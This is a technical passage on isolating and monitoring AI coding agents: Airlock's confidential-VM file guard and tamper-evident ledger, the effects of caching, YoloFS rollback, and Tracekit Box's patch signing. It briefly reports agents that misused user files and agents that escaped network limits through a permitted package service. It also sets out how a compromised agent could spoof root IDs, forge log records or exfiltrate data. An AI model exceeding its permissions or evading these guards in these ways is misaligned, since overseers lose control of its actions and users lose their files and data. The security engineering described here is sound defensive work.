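| File permissions carry over | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| User can add a file from outside the shared folder | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| User can paste an image into the agent's session | yes | no | no | no | no |
| User can copy text from that session to the host | yes | no | no | no | no |
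| Tests passed, out of nine | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Prasakis developed SideKernel and also designed and ran the tests. His written definition of the second test in the table excludes commands typed on the host, but he passed three competitors that need one. Applied strictly, the definition would lower each of their scores by one point. The tests measure whether a feature exists, not how safe it is. Adding a file with the user's approval preserves some control over what the agent can read, which sharing a whole folder gives up from the start.

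### Checking each request

A file server outside the guest is a compromise between sharing a whole folder and withholding it. The agent sees an ordinary folder, but the files stay on the server until the guest requests them. The server checks each request against a policy before answering. Even a compromised guest kernel has to pass this check to get data it has not yet received.

This works only while the agent can't tamper with the server. If the server runs on an ordinary host, an agent that escapes its virtual machine may take over the server too. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for this case, assuming that the agent may control its guest's kernel and that the host may be working with the agent.

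Airlock therefore runs the agent and the guard in separate confidential virtual machines, whose private memory the host can't read. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. It has one device for files and one for network connections, and the guard's machine serves both.

The two machines exchange requests through a block of shared memory. Trusted firmware keeps the host out of this memory, prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host, and passes notifications directly between the machines. The firmware also includes these restrictions in a signed report, so an outsider can check them. The host still decides when each machine runs, so it can stop the agent's work. It might also exchange information with the agent through the timing of device accesses.

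### How Airlock decides on a file

Airlock calls the part that controls files its "file reference monitor". It consists of a file server, which carries out requests, and a policy engine, which decides on them. Suppose the agent opens `/work/config.py` for writing:

1. The guest's kernel writes a FUSE request into the shared memory.
2. The file server finds the path inside the folder it exports to the guest.
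3. The policy engine compares the path with its rules. Each rule grants reading or writing for one path and, if the path is a folder, for everything below it.
4. If the rules allow the access, the server opens the file, and the engine stores the rights for this open file.
5. Later reads and writes refer to the open file by number, and the engine applies the stored rights.

Finding the path safely matters because the guard's machine and the agent's machine have different root folders. The guard stores the agent's files under `/srv/Airlock`, which the agent's machine mounts as its root. If the agent creates a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd`, the link should lead to `/srv/Airlock/etc/passwd`. If the server let its own kernel follow the link, it would open the guard's `/etc/passwd`, and another link could lead to the guard's credentials. Airlock never follows a link out of the exported folder.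 A guard that checks paths must also control renames and hard links, because the agent could otherwise use them to give a protected file a new name in a folder it may read.

The engine arranges its rules in layers and loads the basic ones before the agent's machine starts. When the operator launches an agent, the engine adds that agent's own policy, which can only narrow what the basic layers allow. The same policy configures Landlock inside the guest. Each layer applies to particular user and group IDs, and the engine refuses requests from users that no layer covers.

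The guest's kernel supplies these numbers, so an agent that controls the kernel could apparently label its requests as coming from root. The engine would then apply the rules for root, without the restrictions it had added for the agent. With a compromised kernel, the engine would therefore reliably protect only files that no user in the guest may access. To protect `answers.json` from such an agent, the operator would need to exclude it for every user in the basic layers or leave it out of the exported folder.

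### A log that the guard cannot rewrite

Even the guard's machine may have a flaw, so Airlock copies its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones:

1. The guard records each creation, renaming and deletion. It combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record, so the log shows that the agent read a file but not each separate read.
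2. It includes in every record a hash of the previous one. Changing an old record would break the chain.
3. By default, it sends an entry to the ledger every two seconds. The entry contains a hash that covers all new records, and as many of the records themselves as fit into 8 KiB.
4. It stores the signed receipt that the ledger returns.

The guard adds a record every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped. The chain begins with the signed report about the guard's machine, which identifies the software that wrote the log.

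If an agent takes over the guard, it can add false records and delete the guard's local copy, but it can't change records already in the ledger. If a record takes 200 bytes, only about 40 fit into one entry, so after a burst of file operations the ledger may hold only a count of the records that didn't fit. File records from the last few seconds may also be missing, because the guard serves files without waiting for the ledger.

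The guard waits before opening a new HTTPS connection, which added 259 ms per connection, or 3.8 seconds for an average task with 14.6 connections. Recording file requests added only about 0.07 seconds per task.

### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing features. They measured Airlock on a Radxa development board, with software that emulates these features. The figures below compare Airlock with an agent that accesses the disk directly from its confidential machine, or with two programs that exchange messages inside one such machine:

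| Operation | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Reads from the guest's page cache | less than 1% |
| 4 KB writes that bypass the caches | 14% longer |
| 1 MB reads that bypass the caches | 3–6% lower throughput |
| 1 MB writes that bypass the caches | 10% lower throughput |
| 4 KB writes, each followed by `fsync` | 2.5 times as long, 35% lower throughput |
| Exchange of a 64-byte message | 12% shorter |
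| Exchange of a 256 KB message | 118% longer |
| Large transfers between agent and guard | 51–70% lower throughput |

The `fsync` test is slow because every write must reach the guard and then its disk before the program can continue. Databases and package managers that save their data this way would slow down the most. The large transfers still reached at least 4.1 Gbit/s, more than the board's 2.5 Gbit/s network port can carry. On a server with a faster connection, the guard could become the bottleneck.

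On 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average duration rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. With the external log, it was 95.0 seconds. Most of that time went to the model. Local work, including shell commands and file accesses, took 33% longer even without the log. Some of the slowdown may be because the agent's machine had two processors and 2 GB of memory in this test instead of three processors and 3 GB, as the guard needed the rest.

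Abdollahi and colleagues expect real hardware to be faster, partly because newer processors can deliver device interrupts without involving the host. They can't confirm this with emulation. They also didn't check whether the agents' answers were correct.

An untrusted host could also replace the guard's disk with an older copy. Protecting against this slowed large reads from 112 to 14 MB a second on the board, whose processor has no encryption instructions.

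### Refusing, delaying, recording and undoing

A server that checks every request doesn't control everything the agent does with the data. Suppose the operator withdraws permission to read a customer list a minute after the agent reads it. The server can refuse to open the file again, but the contents may still be in the guest's page cache, in a copy the agent made in `/dev/shm`, or in the agent's conversation with the model. Airlock also sets a file's access rights when the guest opens it, so the guest may be able to keep reading a file that is already open.

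Most of these operations never reach the server, for the reasons behind the earlier comparison of storage paths. The table shows what a file server outside the guest can do, assuming that the guest caches reads and writes:

| Operation | Refuse | Delay | Record | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read of a file | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Later read from the guest's cache | no | no | no | no |
| Change to a file | yes, when the guest opens it for writing | yes, by holding that request | when the data arrive | if the server keeps the old version |
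| Rename or deletion | yes | yes | yes | if the server keeps the old version |
| Copy in the guest's memory | no | no | no | no |

The best time for the server to refuse a change is when the guest opens the file. With writeback caching, which Airlock uses, a write call can succeed before the server has received any data. If the server rejects the data later, the program may already have continued as though the data had been saved.

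Delaying a request gives a person time to decide, but the program has to wait. A two-minute delay may exceed the harness's time limit, and the agent may then look for another way to do the same thing.

A guard can undo only changes to files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was clear, the user could not fully recover. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them, and saves intermediate states that the agent can return to. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them.

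YoloFS runs in the kernel of the user's own machine, so it doesn't protect against an agent that controls that kernel. A file server outside the guest could also keep the agent's changes separate from the original files, which would then survive a compromised guest. Neither design can undo a read. Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can "unread" a leaked credential, so the guard has to refuse access to it in advance.

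### What turning off caching would change

An operator can reduce these gaps by telling the guest not to cache the files. QEMU's documentation for an older version of virtiofsd describes a setting that forbids caching, which improves consistency but reduces performance. Frank's 2025 patch to the documentation of the virtualization platform Proxmox describes a milder setting that lets the guest cache names and other metadata but otherwise works much like the no-caching setting.

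If the guest's kernel follows this instruction, the server receives repeated reads and each separate write. If the server checks the current policy at each request, not only when the guest opens a file, it can stop further reads after the operator withdraws permission. The guest also needs less memory, because the server can keep one cached copy for several guests.

The cost depends mainly on the number of requests:

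added time ≈ number of additional requests × time per request

On Airlock's board, exchanging a small message between the two machines took 30.9 microseconds. Suppose a test run reads 200 MiB that the guest would otherwise have cached. If the program reads 4 KiB at a time, it makes 51,200 requests, which would take about 1.6 seconds. If it reads 128 KiB at a time, it makes only 1,600, which would take 0.05 seconds plus the time to copy the data. Small writes would also be slower. A program that writes a 1 MB log 100 bytes at a time would make 10,000 requests that the guest could otherwise combine, adding about 0.3 seconds. These estimates leave out disk access and the server's own work, so the real delays would be longer.

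Turning off caching only for sensitive files is much faster than turning it off for every file. If the agent reads 50 small files ten times each, the 500 requests take about 15 ms. Most project files and libraries can stay in the cache.

But the caching mode is only an instruction to the guest's kernel. A compromised kernel can ignore it and serve later reads from data it kept after the first. Even an uncompromised kernel can't stop a program from keeping a copy in its own memory. Turning off caching therefore improves the record of reads by a guest that still works as intended, but it doesn't give the server control over data it has already sent.

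### Deciding at the exits

Tracekit Box avoids this per-request overhead by letting the agent work freely on a copy of the project. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. Commands from outside, network connections, credentials and finished work pass through a daemon on the host. For each outside command, connection and file to export, the daemon requests a decision from a separate program, the signer, which also signs the record. Reading a file in the workspace needs no decision because the operator already chose which files to include when filling the disk.

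When the job ends, the guest produces a patch, a list of the changes to its workspace. The host treats this patch as untrusted:

1. It reads the patch with strict rules and checks that git understands it the same way.
2. It builds the resulting files in a temporary folder, with the user's git settings turned off so that the patch can't start other programs.
3. It asks the signer about each file. Files that could affect later runs, such as build workflows, also need the user's explicit consent.
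4. It checks that the user's project hasn't changed in the meantime.
5. It writes the approved files.

If the signer refuses any file, the host writes none. If writing fails halfway, the host reports which files it has already changed but does not restore them.

The signer receives each file's name, its permissions and a hash of its new contents, but not the contents. It can therefore hold back a change to a build workflow, but someone has to read the patch to check whether a bug fix is correct. Changes outside the workspace are lost when the sandbox stops.

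Anyone can later check the signed record for alterations. It lists the commands the harness started and the connections the agent opened, but not every process or file access inside the sandbox. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box allows no further commands or connections. It also stops the sandbox if it can't save an important record, so that a gap isn't mistaken for inactivity. In all the published runs, the signer used the same account as the daemon, so another program under that account could have forged a record.

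Even when a guard controls the files, the agent can still use the network to send out anything it can read. Tracekit Box can restrict which servers the agent contacts, but it doesn't check what the agent sends them, and a permitted server may forward the data elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents without direct internet access got out through a package service they were allowed to use.

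*Tracekit Box* reports that the complete system passed all 13 checks, including tests of blocking a connection, hiding a credential and exporting a patch. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, which the developers fixed. One flaw could have let an unusual web request send a real credential to the wrong server while the record named the right one. The developers have not yet had a capable agent try to escape, or measured how much the decisions slow down the agent's work.
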